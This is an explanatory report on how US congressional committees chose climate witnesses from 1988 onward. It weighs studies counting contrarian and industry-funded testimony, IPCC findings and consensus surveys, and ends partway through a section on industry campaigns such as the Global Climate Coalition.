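# Industry-Funded and Contrarian Witnesses in Congressional Climate Hearings, and What They Predict for Hearings on AI Risk

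## Congressional hearings and the state of climate science, 1988 to today

At many United States congressional hearings on climate change from the early 1990s onward, scientists who agreed with the main scientific assessments of the time testified alongside one or two who thought those assessments wrong or overstated. Some of the dissenters, but not all, received income from coal, oil and other companies that stood to lose from limits on emissions. People who have studied the hearings still disagree about their effect. Some think the panels showed legislators a real dispute. Others think they prolonged the dispute in Washington after it had largely ended among specialists, and so helped delay legislation. The question is relevant again because, since 2023, committees have been hearing from experts who disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

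Judging any of the climate panels requires knowing how Congress assembles a panel and what climate scientists had established by the day it met.

### How a committee hearing works

At a hearing, a House or Senate committee questions invited witnesses. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, calls the hearing and sets its subject. Hearings inform members and the public, help members gauge how strongly people support a proposal, and build a public record, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a guide updated in 2006 by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The guide also covers ways of attracting the press, and treats the "political message" a committee wants to send as an ordinary consideration in deciding whether to hold a hearing. A committee may hold a hearing and never draft or vote on a bill, according to CRS's *Types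 of Committee Hearings* (2026).

Witnesses can testify only if they are invited. Committees generally aim for a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The majority picks most of the witnesses, and the minority usually picks one or a few. *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Committee on Rules training sheet for Republican members, described two common arrangements: some committees gave the minority a third of the places, and others gave it one place per panel. Since 1971, House rules have also entitled the minority, on request, to at least one day with its own witnesses. Members seldom invoke this rule because the majority usually invites the minority's witnesses after some negotiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The chair still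 controls who is invited, and *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) found that partisan considerations affect whom committees choose.

The House's *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* for the Congress that began in 2025 set out a typical hearing procedure. Each witness files a written statement 48 hours ahead, where practicable, and then speaks for five minutes. Members question the witnesses for five minutes each, alternating between the parties, and nobody gets a second turn until every member who wants a first has had one. Members then have ten days to send further questions in writing. Committees seldom limit the length of the written statement, and they rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, according to a companion guide to testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A witness may therefore put a long and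 careful statement into the record, while members at the hearing hear only five minutes of it.

Witnesses with opposed views often sit on the same panel. The House Rules staff advised members to take advantage of this by quoting one witness's claim to another and asking for a response, which "often elicits a lively debate".

These rules allocate witness places by party, without reference to the balance of expert opinion. The joint committee of Congress that first proposed the minority's right assumed in its 1966 final report that witnesses for "both sides of the issue" would normally testify. That is a sensible norm for questions of policy, but on a question of fact it can produce the same mix of witnesses whether specialists are split evenly or ninety-nine to one. The proportions can also reverse when control of the House changes, even if the science has not changed.

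### Hansen's testimony in 1988

On 23 June 1988, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held the hearing that made global warming a national political subject. Its organisers wanted publicity. An aide to Senator Timothy Wirth recalled in Grist, an environmental magazine, that they had looked for a date when Washington would be really hot. The temperature that day reached 101°F (38°C), and fifteen television cameras were in the room.

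James Hansen, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, is the witness people remember. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) concluded that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began, that the warming was large enough to ascribe to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that in computer simulations the effect was already strong enough to change the odds of summer heat waves.

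Hansen's famous figure of 99 percent was his confidence that the warming was a real trend, a narrower claim than most retellings suggest. Global temperature had risen about 0.4°C above its 1950 to 1980 average, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1 percent. He argued separately that the greenhouse effect was the cause, because the amount of warming matched what climate models predicted and some of its details fitted too, such as a stratosphere that seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed. He gave no percentage for this conclusion, and told the senators that in these details the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge". He also said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

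The Associated Press reported the caveat about the drought, but it presented the 1 percent as the chance that Hansen was wrong about the cause. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described him as 99 percent certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

Within weeks, according to the same magazine, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. The main climate bills since then have been Wirth's National Energy Policy Act (1988), the McCain-Lieberman Climate Stewardship Act (2003, with a new version in 2005), the Lieberman-Warner Climate Security Act (2007), the Waxman-Markey American Clean Energy and Security Act (2009), the Kerry-Lieberman American Power Act (2010) and the Inflation Reduction Act (2022).

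### What the IPCC concluded, and when

The usual measure of what climate scientists knew at a given date is the series of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses published research every five to eight years. Government delegates approve each summary line by line, so oil-exporting governments have accepted the wording too. According to *IPCC*, McSweeney's (2021) comparison of the reports for the website Carbon Brief, Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the word "unequivocal" in 2021 before the delegates settled on a sentence that kept it.

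| Year | Conclusion about the human part in warming | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far "could be largely due to this natural variability" | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | Above 66 percent |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 90 percent |
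| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to have been the dominant cause since the mid-20th century | Above 95 percent |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gas concentrations and that this would warm the surface further. It predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked. It did not claim that human-caused warming had already been detected. The rise of 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century was about as large as natural climate variability, which could equally have masked a still larger human effect. The summary projected that unequivocal detection would take a decade or more.

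James Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that scientists had already detected greenhouse warming. That claim went beyond the scientific consensus at the time, and a scientist who disputed it before a committee in 1989 or 1990 would have been in line with the IPCC's more cautious 1990 assessment.

The later reports rely on a method called fingerprinting. Researchers run a climate model with only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes, and again with greenhouse gases and other pollution added. They compare each result with the observed pattern of warming across the globe and at different heights in the atmosphere. The IPCC (2007) recounts that by 2001, natural influences alone could account for some of the warming in the first half of the 20th century, but not for the warming in the second half or the changes at different heights. Because the models might understate how much the climate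 varies on its own, researchers tried at least doubling the models' natural variance and found that even this was unlikely to cancel the human signal.

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after carbon dioxide in the air doubles, lasted much longer than uncertainty about attribution. In 2013 the IPCC still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate, as McSweeney notes. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C.

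### How far scientists agree

Researchers have measured scientific agreement on climate change by surveying scientists and by counting papers. In a 2009 survey, 80 percent of Earth scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, as did 97.4 percent of the climate specialists among them. Peter Doran, a co-author of that survey, and his colleagues repeated it in September 2019, SciTechDaily reported. Agreement among all Earth scientists had risen to 91.1 percent, a member of the team wrote in Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. Among climate experts it was 98.7 percent, according to an online encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *Scientific consensus on climate change*.

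Counts of papers give similar or higher figures. A 2013 study found 97 percent agreement among papers published between 1991 and 2012. A Cornell University team examined 88,125 papers from 2012 to November 2020 and found more than 99.9 percent in agreement, as reported in Lab Manager's *More than 99.9 Percent of Studies Agree*. The two counts are roughly comparable because both teams searched the same database, though the Cornell team added a search term, according to The Conversation.

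The economist Richard Tol objected to the 2013 figure because it covers only papers that took a position on the cause of warming. The HeraldNet column *There’s no scientific debate about climate change* explains that the share shrinks if papers that took no position are included. This is correct, but silence is weak evidence of dissent, since most papers in any field do not restate its basic findings. The Cornell figure is safest as a measure of how rarely published papers dispute the human cause. Surveys of people who publish on climate avoid the problem and consistently find agreement well above 90 percent.

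All these numbers concern the cause of warming. They provide little information about how much warming is coming, how harmful it will be, or what Congress should do, and a scientist among the 98.7 percent could still think the danger exaggerated. Agreement about the cause is much lower among the public. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) summarises a May 2026 survey in which 48 percent of Americans said that warming is mostly the result of human activity.

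A witness who told Congress in 1991 that nobody had yet shown a human cause for the observed warming was close to the IPCC's own text. By 2017, the same statement contradicted a finding that the IPCC held with at least 95 percent confidence and that nearly all specialists shared. A witness who denied that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet at all was already outside the mainstream in 1991. Donella Meadows, in a newspaper column on the 1990 report, quoted the British climatologist Christopher Folland's complaint that in America "a few extreme viewpoints have taken center stage". But a witness who put climate sensitivity at 1.5 or 2°C in 2017 was still at the low end of the IPCC's likely range, and that estimate became a fringe position, or close to one, only in 2021.

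### Contrarian, industry-funded, and the two kinds of doubt

A *contrarian witness* disputes the mainstream scientific assessment of whether warming is happening, whether humans are causing it, how large it is or how dangerous it is. A *mainstream witness*'s testimony agrees with the main assessments of the time. An *industry-funded witness* works for a business with a stake in the policy, is paid by one for research or consulting, or belongs to an institution that one funds. A witness can be contrarian without being industry-funded, or industry-funded without being contrarian.

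Industry funding and contrarian views do not always go together. *Testimony for the U.S. Select Committee on Climate Change* (Oreskes, 2019) reported an analysis of forty years of communications by the oil company ExxonMobil. Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, is a severe critic of the industry, yet about 80 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and internal documents in the analysis acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. By contrast, 81 percent of the company's paid newspaper editorials expressed doubt. A company scientist who had read a committee one of the papers acknowledging human-caused climate change would have been an industry-funded witness with mainstream views. A professor who thinks the IPCC is wrong is a contrarian even without company money.

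*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally supported when the relevant experts are heavily on one side. Inside Climate News' *In Congressional Hearings, Amateurs Invited to Confuse Climate Science* describes a fairly clear case, a House subcommittee hearing in March 2009. The Republican minority's witness was Christopher Monckton, a British journalist with no scientific training, who told members that the world was in a period of cooling. When Tom Karl, who directed the government's National Climatic Data Center, was asked at the same hearing whether Monckton was lying, he said he would have to check the data. That is a proper answer for a scientist, but a member new to the subject could have taken it for a disagreement between equals. Two years earlier the IPCC had called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal", as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal"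 on human-caused warming* (2021) recalls. Whether including a dissenter makes a panel falsely balanced depends on the claim, the date, and whether anyone tells the members how opinion divides among experts who aren't testifying.

*Manufactured doubt* is a deliberate effort by an interested party to make a scientific finding look less certain than it is, to delay regulation. According to Oreskes, the Western Fuels Association, a coal trade group, ran a national media campaign in the early 1990s arguing that spending money on a problem that might not exist would be wasteful. Showing manufactured doubt requires evidence of intent, such as internal memos or campaign plans, which transcripts of testimony rarely provide. A sincere contrarian can greatly help such a campaign without joining it.

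## How witnesses are chosen and how many were contrarian

A committee's chair decides who testifies, and the minority party negotiates for a share of the witness slots. The broadest evidence on how chairs use that power comes from Ban and colleagues, who collected the records of 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted the 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by employer.

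Across all subjects, federal agencies supply the most witnesses, at 25 percent. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together supply 17 percent, and universities and think tanks supply 8.5 percent. Congress hears from business about twice as often as from researchers, so a climate hearing with more executives than professors is not unusual in itself.

Nobody can count contrarians from these data. The data put universities and think tanks in one category, so an oceanographer from a state university is coded the same as a fellow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Ban and colleagues also did not code witnesses' opinions. Researchers can estimate ideology from campaign donations, but many witnesses have never donated, and the groups that do donate are more conservative than the groups that don't.

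### When committees look for expertise

The data are more useful for understanding when committees want experts at all. Ban and colleagues compare witnesses by how much "analytical" information their testimony contains, a concept they take from the political scientist Kevin Esterling. Agency officials, academics and think tank staff can offer more of it than most witnesses. Ban and colleagues argue that whether a committee invites such people depends heavily on party interest.

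Committees invite academics, think tank staff and officials at higher rates when a hearing has no bill attached. At hearings on a specific bill, they turn more to labor unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose testimony helps members judge the bill's likely impact and build a case for it. This pattern fits the view that chairs are freer to hear what experts think before they commit to a bill and have a position to defend.

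Committees also invite more agency officials when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. When control is divided, they invite fewer officials and more people from think tanks, universities and Congress, especially on issues that the president has made a priority. Many of the government's climate scientists work for agencies such as NASA. From 1995 to 2000 those agencies answered to President Clinton, a Democrat, while Republicans ran Congress. A Republican chair who distrusted the administration's officials would therefore have had a reason to replace some mainstream witnesses with people from think tanks, even if he had no opinion about the climate.

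The third finding concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff agency that advised members of Congress on scientific questions until the new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared committees that had relied heavily on information from within Congress with committees that had not, before and after the abolition. The committees that had relied on it most invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterwards, instead of making up the loss with more outside scientists. Perhaps committees need staff who understand a subject to know whom to invite.

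Individual hearings still involve bargaining over witnesses. In April 2009 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held several days of hearings on the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill, with former Vice President Al Gore among the witnesses. Oil & Gas Journal's *Gingrich's eloquent solo on cap-and-trade bill's shortcomings* (2009) reports that Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker with no background in climate science, testified after Gore though he was not on the original schedule. A Republican committee source told the journal that negotiations to bring more balance to the hearings had begun more than a week earlier.

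The minority does not always get the witness it asks for. Later that year a House committee planned a hearing on fraudulent letters to members of Congress about the bill. According to a Republican account in The Washington Times (2009), the majority widened the subject to coal industry lobbying in general, the minority then asked for a witness, and the office of the Democratic chair, Edward Markey, refused. The minority could name a witness but could not send the formal invitation. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but it is consistent with what the rules allow.

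### Five contrarians in the 1990s

Three research teams have counted climate witnesses systematically, and their results at first look incompatible. In the earliest count, *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), the sociologists McCright and Dunlap studied whether the Republican victory in the November 1994 congressional elections had given more room to scientists who disputed global warming. They searched an index of congressional documents under "greenhouse effect" for 1990 to 1997. After dropping budget hearings and those that dealt with warming only in passing, they had 37 hearings and 287 testimonies.

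They looked for five people: the astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas, the climatologists Robert Balling and Patrick Michaels, the atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen, and Fred Singer, a retired professor of environmental science. All five called themselves sceptics of human-caused climate change, and all but Balling held positions at conservative think tanks. Because the count was based on names and affiliations, any other scientist who told a committee the same things would have gone into a different category. The five gave 13 testimonies, so 13 is a minimum for contrarian testimony at these hearings.

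McCright and Dunlap put the five in a larger category with industry representatives and other conservative think tank fellows. The yearly numbers are small.

| Year | Testimonies by industry and its allies | Of these, by the five contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3 | 0 |
| 1991 | 15 | 3 |
| 1992 | 8 | 2 |
| 1993 | 4 | 0 |
| 1994 | 7 | 2 |
| 1995 | 3 | 1 |
| 1996 | 6 | 4 |
| 1997 | 14 | 1 |

The best-known result compares the five with all the "conventional" natural scientists, meaning those who were not listed as contrarians, were not government administrators and were not affiliated with industry or an environmental group. The conventional scientists greatly outnumbered the five until 1994, but from 1995 the two groups testified about equally often.

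That is correct but can easily mislead. The five gave seven testimonies in the five years up to 1994 and six in the three years after, a modest increase in the yearly rate. Testimonies by conventional scientists changed more, falling from 34 in 1992, the year of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, to one in 1997. That year, one contrarian and one conventional scientist testified, so inviting one more conventional scientist would have cut the contrarian share from a half to a third.

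The contrarian share of natural scientists' testimony had already reached 25 percent (two out of eight) in 1994, when Democrats still controlled both chambers. The members elected that November did not take their seats until January 1995. Hearings on warming had also become rarer by then, falling from nine in 1992 to an average of three a year between 1994 and 1997. McCright and Dunlap had too little evidence to say whether the new majority was deliberately keeping the subject off the agenda.

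It also matters who counts as a conventional scientist. Administrators of government agencies and research programmes gave 104 of the 287 testimonies, more than any other group, and nearly two thirds of those in 1995. Some were scientists who could report the mainstream assessment with authority. A witness like James Hansen, who ran a NASA institute, might be classed as either an administrator or a conventional scientist. Leaving administrators out makes sense when measuring which independent scientists a committee chose to hear, but less sense when measuring how often members heard the mainstream view.

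Testimony from industry grew the most by 1997. Industry and its allies gave under 10 percent of testimonies in 1993 and 54 percent (14 of 26) in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference on limiting emissions. Only one of those 14 came from the five contrarians. The decline in ordinary scientists therefore seems to reflect two developments. Committees were moving from the science to the cost of a treaty, which brings in interested parties of every kind (environmental groups also reached their highest share in 1997, at 15 percent). Ban and colleagues also found that some committees were inviting fewer technical witnesses on all subjects after 1995. The Republican takeover probably helped the contrarians, as McCright and Dunlap argue, but with thirteen testimonies over eight years, it is hard to say by how much.

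### Thirty-nine years of testimony

*Scientists’ views and positions on global warming and climate change* (Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the scientists who testified at congressional hearings were more divided than scientists in general. This might explain why members of Congress kept saying that scientists were divided. The team collected 1,350 testimonies from 253 hearings between 1969 and 2007, using the search terms "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas". Two trained assistants coded what each witness said.

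A "scientist" in this study is any professor, researcher or analyst from a research institution or the research unit of an agency, company or advocacy group. These scientists gave 752 of the testimonies. For each testimony, coders recorded whether the witness thought climate change was happening and whether human activity caused it at least in part. They coded each answer as yes, not sure, no, or no stated stance.

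Of the 446 scientists' testimonies that took a position on whether climate change was happening, 86 percent affirmed it, 12 percent expressed uncertainty and 2 percent denied it. Of the 281 that took a position on the human contribution, the figures were 78, 19 and 3 percent. Of the 614 that stated a policy position, 96 percent favoured some policy to limit climate change or adapt to it. Liu and colleagues concluded that the hearings had given Congress a fair picture of scientific opinion, and that members' disagreement must have another explanation, such as ideology or business interests.

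They also compared Congresses by party. Park, Liu and Vedlitz (2014) had suggested that the party in control affects which witnesses a Congress calls on climate change, and so what information it receives. In *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld had also examined the content of climate hearings to find the source of the partisan divide. If party control matters a great deal, scientists' testimony should have differed between Republican and Democratic Congresses, and it did differ somewhat.

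| Scientists' testimonies with a stated position | Democrats control both chambers | Republicans control both chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening: yes | 268 of 300 (89%) | 72 of 93 (77%) |
| Not sure | 29 (10%) | 15 (16%) |
| No | 3 (1%) | 6 (6%) |
| Humans contribute: yes | 154 of 182 (85%) | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| Not sure | 26 (14%) | 10 (16%) |
| No | 2 (1%) | 5 (8%) |
| Favours policy action | 400 of 410 (98%) | 130 of 146 (89%) |

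The differences between the parties are statistically significant, but the test treats each testimony as independent, and some people testified more than once. Five testimonies denying a human contribution could come from two or three witnesses. Flat denials were rare, but they made up a several times larger share of testimonies under Republican control.

The comparison may understate the effect of party. Republicans controlled both chambers only from 1995 onwards, so every scientist in their column testified when the evidence for a human influence was already fairly strong. The Democratic column goes back to 1969 and includes many years when a careful scientist might well have been unsure. The table leaves out testimonies from periods when each party held one chamber, mostly in the early and middle 1980s, and these show how much the date matters. Subtracting the two columns from the totals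 leaves 36 scientists' testimonies with a position on the human contribution. In 18 of these the scientist said yes, and in 17 the scientist was unsure. Most of those 17 witnesses were probably not contrarian by the standards of their day.

The same pooling makes the 78 percent figure hard to compare with surveys of scientists. Liu and colleagues regard it as close to the general agreement among climate scientists. It is close to the share of all Earth scientists in the 2009 survey, roughly four in five, who called human activity a significant factor in warming, and Liu and colleagues define a scientist about as broadly as that survey did. Among the survey's climate specialists, the share was 97 percent. If specialists are the right comparison, about one in five of the scientists who took a position before Congress declined to affirm a human role, against about one in forty specialists. Much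 of that gap may come from the early decades, but even in the Republican Congresses of 1995 to 2006, almost one in four declined to affirm a human role.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether a scientist's employer affected the testimony. They divided scientists into academic, government and advocacy groups, and majorities in all three gave the mainstream answers. Scientists in the advocacy group were the least likely to affirm a human contribution, at 74 percent, compared with 82 percent of government scientists. This is limited evidence about industry funding, because the advocacy group combines researchers from companies with researchers from environmental organisations, and the combined figure would hide any sharp disagreement between them.

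### The cap-and-trade years

*Defeating cap-and-trade* (Nanko and Coan, 2024) covers a shorter and more heated period. It lists every witness at congressional hearings on cap and trade and on climate science from 2003 to 2010, the year the Waxman-Markey bill failed in the Senate, and matches them with data on interest groups, lobbying and campaign donations.

Nanko and Coan are much less reassuring than Liu and colleagues. They conclude that contrarians had widespread access to the cap-and-trade hearings, and disproportionate access to the central hearings of the committees with jurisdiction over the bills. Those committees can amend or stop a bill. Nanko and Coan also judge that scientists who denied the consensus were over-represented compared with their numbers in the field.

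Contrarians can get disproportionate access to hearings without a conspiracy, because the minority party commonly chooses a third of the witnesses. If a committee seats nine witnesses and the minority fills its three places with contrarians, a third of the panel disputes a view that well over 90 percent of specialists hold. Republicans controlled both chambers from 2003 to 2006 and could have invited contrarians as the majority. Democrats controlled both from 2007 to 2010, so contrarians in those years would mostly have been invited by the minority.

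Nanko and Coan also found that contrarian witnesses were more likely to appear where the fossil fuel industry spent more on lobbying and campaign donations. They read this as a sign of a coordinated effort to obstruct the legislation. That is plausible, since lobbyists do suggest witnesses to committee staff, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Companies tend to give money to members who already agree with them, and a member from a coal state might invite a contrarian with or without the donation. Spending also rises when a bill becomes a serious threat, which is when committees hold hearings on it and opponents look for witnesses.

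Related evidence suggests that party explains more than money. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla, Nanko and colleagues, 2026) examines what members said about climate in floor speeches. After allowing for other factors, it estimates that a Republican's speech had a 9.5 percent chance of containing a contrarian claim and a Democrat's 0.8 percent. Members with more fossil fuel donations, or with more fossil fuel workers in their districts, made such claims more often, but these effects were relatively weak. Giving a speech is different from choosing a witness, but if donations have only a small effect on what members say once party is taken into account, a strong independent effect on whom they invite would be a little surprising.

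A simpler count from 2009 also covers the Senate and House committees that handled the cap-and-trade bills. A coalition of consumer and environmental groups, including Public Citizen and AARP, which represents older Americans, tallied the witnesses at five hearings on climate legislation, three before the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee and two before House Energy and Commerce. *Industry Witnesses' Dominance of Hill Climate Hearings Irks Consumer Advocates* (Mulkern, 2009), an article for the news service Greenwire, reported the tally.

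| Witnesses from | Number |
|---|---|
| Energy companies and interests | 33 |
| Schools and think tanks | 25 |
| Government | 25 |
| Companies outside energy | 15 |
| Environmental groups | 13 |
| Consumer groups | 2 |

Energy interests supplied 29 percent of these 113 witnesses, and business as a whole supplied 42 percent. The coalition had an interest in the result because it wanted more places for consumer groups, but a count by affiliation is hard to distort much. Ban and colleagues' finding about hearings on specific bills would also lead one to expect many business witnesses. The business share is still striking because Democrats who wanted a climate law chaired both committees.

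The tally counts industry witnesses, whether or not they were contrarian. It does not separate firms that opposed the legislation from firms that supported it, and energy companies were on both sides. Duke Energy, a large electric utility, had publicly called for cap and trade, for instance. An executive who accepted the science and argued about the price of permits would be one of the 33.

### Why the counts seem to disagree

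Three teams report findings that can all be right. One found that contrarians came to equal other scientists in number, another that nearly all scientists agreed, and a third that deniers were over-represented.

Much of the difference comes from the denominator each team uses. The thirteen testimonies by McCright and Dunlap's five contrarians are 4.5 percent of all 287 testimonies and 14 percent of the 93 given by natural scientists, excluding administrators. From 1995 to 1997, they are about half. A writer could make contrarians look marginal with the first figure or dominant with the last without making an arithmetical mistake.

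The studies also cover different periods and choose hearings differently. Liu and colleagues included any hearing on climate change, before more than twenty committees, from agriculture to foreign affairs. Many of those hearings were uncontentious. A soil scientist who explained to an agriculture committee how drought affects wheat would count towards the majority. Nanko and Coan studied only hearings about the science or about cap and trade, where each party had the strongest reason to bring in its own experts. An average over 39 years of hearings can therefore describe the whole record fairly but still be a poor guide to the few panels that preceded a vote.

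Of the 752 testimonies by scientists in Liu and colleagues' data, 471, or 63 percent, stated no position on whether humans contribute to climate change. Of the 281 that did, 78 percent affirmed a human role, which is only 29 percent of all the scientists' testimonies. Most of the witnesses who stated no position presumably accepted the mainstream view and were there to discuss something else, but a member listening to them would not have heard them say they accepted it. If the contrarian on a panel spoke about causes and the other scientists spoke about crops or sea walls, the panel would be coded as one dissenter and several witnesses with no stated position.

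Liu and colleagues also set a low bar in their coding question, which asked whether a witness said that human activity caused climate change at least in part. Patrick Michaels and another frequent contrarian witness, John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, have generally accepted that carbon dioxide causes some warming. They disagree with mainstream scientists about how much warming to expect and how far to trust the climate models. A coder who followed the rules could therefore code either of them as a "yes", the same as Hansen.

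Comparing the two older studies shows that something like this must have happened. McCright and Dunlap found thirteen testimonies by five outspoken contrarians in 37 hearings over eight years. Liu and colleagues found only eight testimonies in which scientists denied any human contribution, in 253 hearings over 39 years. The studies used different indexes, but the larger collection very likely includes most of the smaller one. If it includes all of it, at least five of the thirteen contrarian testimonies must have been classified as "yes", "not sure" or "no stated stance", and the number is probably higher.

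The policy question has a similar weakness, because it puts cutting emissions and adapting to warming into one "pro-action" category. A witness who recommended higher sea walls could therefore be counted among the 96 percent in favour of action without having endorsed any limit on carbon dioxide, which was what Congress was arguing about.

For these reasons, Liu and colleagues' data are good evidence that very few scientists told Congress that warming was unreal or entirely natural, but they are much less reliable for counting contrarians more broadly, including witnesses who accept some human-caused warming but dispute its size or danger. McCright and Dunlap's list of names and Nanko and Coan's classification for 2003 to 2010 are better sources on this broader group, though McCright and Dunlap's list is short and its borderline choices are arbitrary.

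### After 2010

All three counts stop by 2010, just before Republicans regained the House. The evidence for later years consists of individual panels, which reporters tended to cover because they were lopsided, and studies that measured something other than witnesses.

In December 2015 Senator Ted Cruz, then running for president, held a hearing titled "Data or Dogma?". Four of its five witnesses were prominent critics of mainstream climate science or policy, as The Nation's *The Princeton Academic Testifying for Ted Cruz’s Climate Hearing Is For-Hire* reported beforehand. In March 2017 the House Science Committee heard from Judith Curry, John Christy, Roger Pielke Jr. and Michael Mann. According to Mother Jones' *A Scientist Just Spent 2 Hours Debating the Biggest Global Warming Deniers* (2017), Mann complained during the hearing that he was the only mainstream witness and that the other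 three represented a "tiny minority" who rejected the consensus or played down its importance.

The 2017 panel illustrates the coding problem. Pielke, a political scientist who studies disaster losses, accepts that humans are changing the climate and has supported a carbon tax. He disagrees with many climate scientists about whether warming has already made disasters more costly. Curry and Christy also accept some human contribution. On Liu and colleagues' question about causes, the panel might therefore have been coded as four scientists in agreement, whereas Mann saw it as three against one. Someone who counted Pielke as mainstream on causes and contrarian on damages could defend either description.

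DeSmog's *House Science Committee Hearing Pits Three Fringe Climate Deniers* (2017) reported a different complaint from the committee's senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson. She said the majority ignored thousands of mainstream scientists and called the same handful of witnesses "over and over again". The figures from the 1990s show the same general pattern, since at most five people gave those thirteen testimonies. Counting testimonies measures how often members heard a view but exaggerates how many scientists held it. A member who attended several hearings would have had to notice that the witnesses were the same to avoid overestimating that number too.

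Two larger datasets extend beyond 2010. *CoCoHD* (2024), a collection of hearing transcripts, includes a monthly score for whether hearings leaned towards fossil fuels or clean energy. By this score, hearings leaned towards clean energy in 2009 and 2010, mostly towards fossil fuels until around 2016, and then back towards clean energy. The move back began while Republicans still controlled both chambers, and the Mann panel took place in the middle of it. So the score clearly does not track the share of contrarian witnesses, and may instead reflect which energy subjects committees were discussing.

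Coan and colleagues trained a language model to recognise specific contrarian claims in floor speeches from 1994 to 2024. Such claims peaked around the Kyoto negotiations in 1997, the cap-and-trade debate of 2008 and 2009, and the Paris climate agreement in 2015. In the run-up to the Waxman-Markey vote, about 15 percent of speeches that mentioned climate change contained one. Attacks on climate policies, mainly over their cost, were about five times as common after 2021 as in the mid-2000s. Members still disputed the science, but claims against the science had always been much rarer.

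If committees chose witnesses along the same lines, recent panels would include fewer people like Lindzen or Singer and more economists and energy executives who say little about the science and argue that the remedy costs too much. Most of these economists and executives would not be contrarian witnesses by the definition used here, and a count of only those witnesses who deny the science would miss them.

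## Industry money behind witnesses and the rules on disclosing it

Many coal and oil companies sent their own executives to make their case to congressional committees. But members know that executives are paid to defend their company's interests, so it helps to have a scientist testify on questions of science. Industries had been enlisting scientists to contest inconvenient findings long before the climate hearings began.

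Brulle (2020), in *Denialism*, traces the practice to the lead industry, which began a 35-year campaign in 1918 to persuade the public that lead was safe. Cigarette makers developed it further in the 1950s with help from the publicity firm Hill and Knowlton. They attacked the scientists who linked smoking to cancer, sponsored research into other causes of cancer, and publicised the results through front organisations with scientific credentials. They only needed to keep the link looking unsettled, not to prove that cigarettes were safe. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

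In a 2007 Newsweek article by Sharon Begley, former senator Timothy Wirth said that opponents of climate policy "patterned what they did after the tobacco industry". Some of the same people and groups took part in both efforts. The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which began in 1993 as a front for the tobacco company Philip Morris, was represented when oil companies planned a climate campaign five years later. This is fair evidence that opponents of climate policy adopted the tobacco industry's methods, but it is little help in judging whether any particular climate scientist was sincere.

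### Three industry campaigns

The Global Climate Coalition (GCC) started in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs its history from tax filings, internal papers, interviews and transcripts. The GCC grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years. Utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 percent of the members on average, and oil and gas only about 15 percent. The GCC's tax filings, which begin in 1994, record $8.3 million of spending.

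The coalition testified before Congress eighteen times under its own name, so anyone who read the witness list could see whom its witnesses represented. By 1990 its representatives had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would be expensive, and developing countries would have to take part.

The Global Climate Coalition's (GCC) links with contrarian scientists are harder to establish. In 1992 it held a press conference with Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer the day before the IPCC presented a new assessment. In 1993 it hired the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison, which planned to cultivate outside experts who would support the coalition's claims. Brulle is confident that the GCC paid people to promote its positions in newspaper editorials, but cannot say whether it paid any contrarian scientists. Researchers have found an application for funding from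 Singer, but it doesn't establish that the coalition paid him.

In a December 1995 memo, the coalition's own scientists told it that virtually all the contrarians' scientific arguments were false, but it kept saying that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory emissions cuts. This is good evidence that the coalition manufactured doubt, but it is not evidence against Michaels or Singer, who may never have seen the memo.

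The Western Fuels Association, a cooperative that supplies coal to publicly owned utilities, worked more closely with scientists. According to a summary by Climate Files, an online archive of industry documents, the association wrote in its 1993 annual report that as a "first step" by its managers, "scientists were found" who doubted much of what others accepted about climate change. The association also financed a research symposium in 1990.

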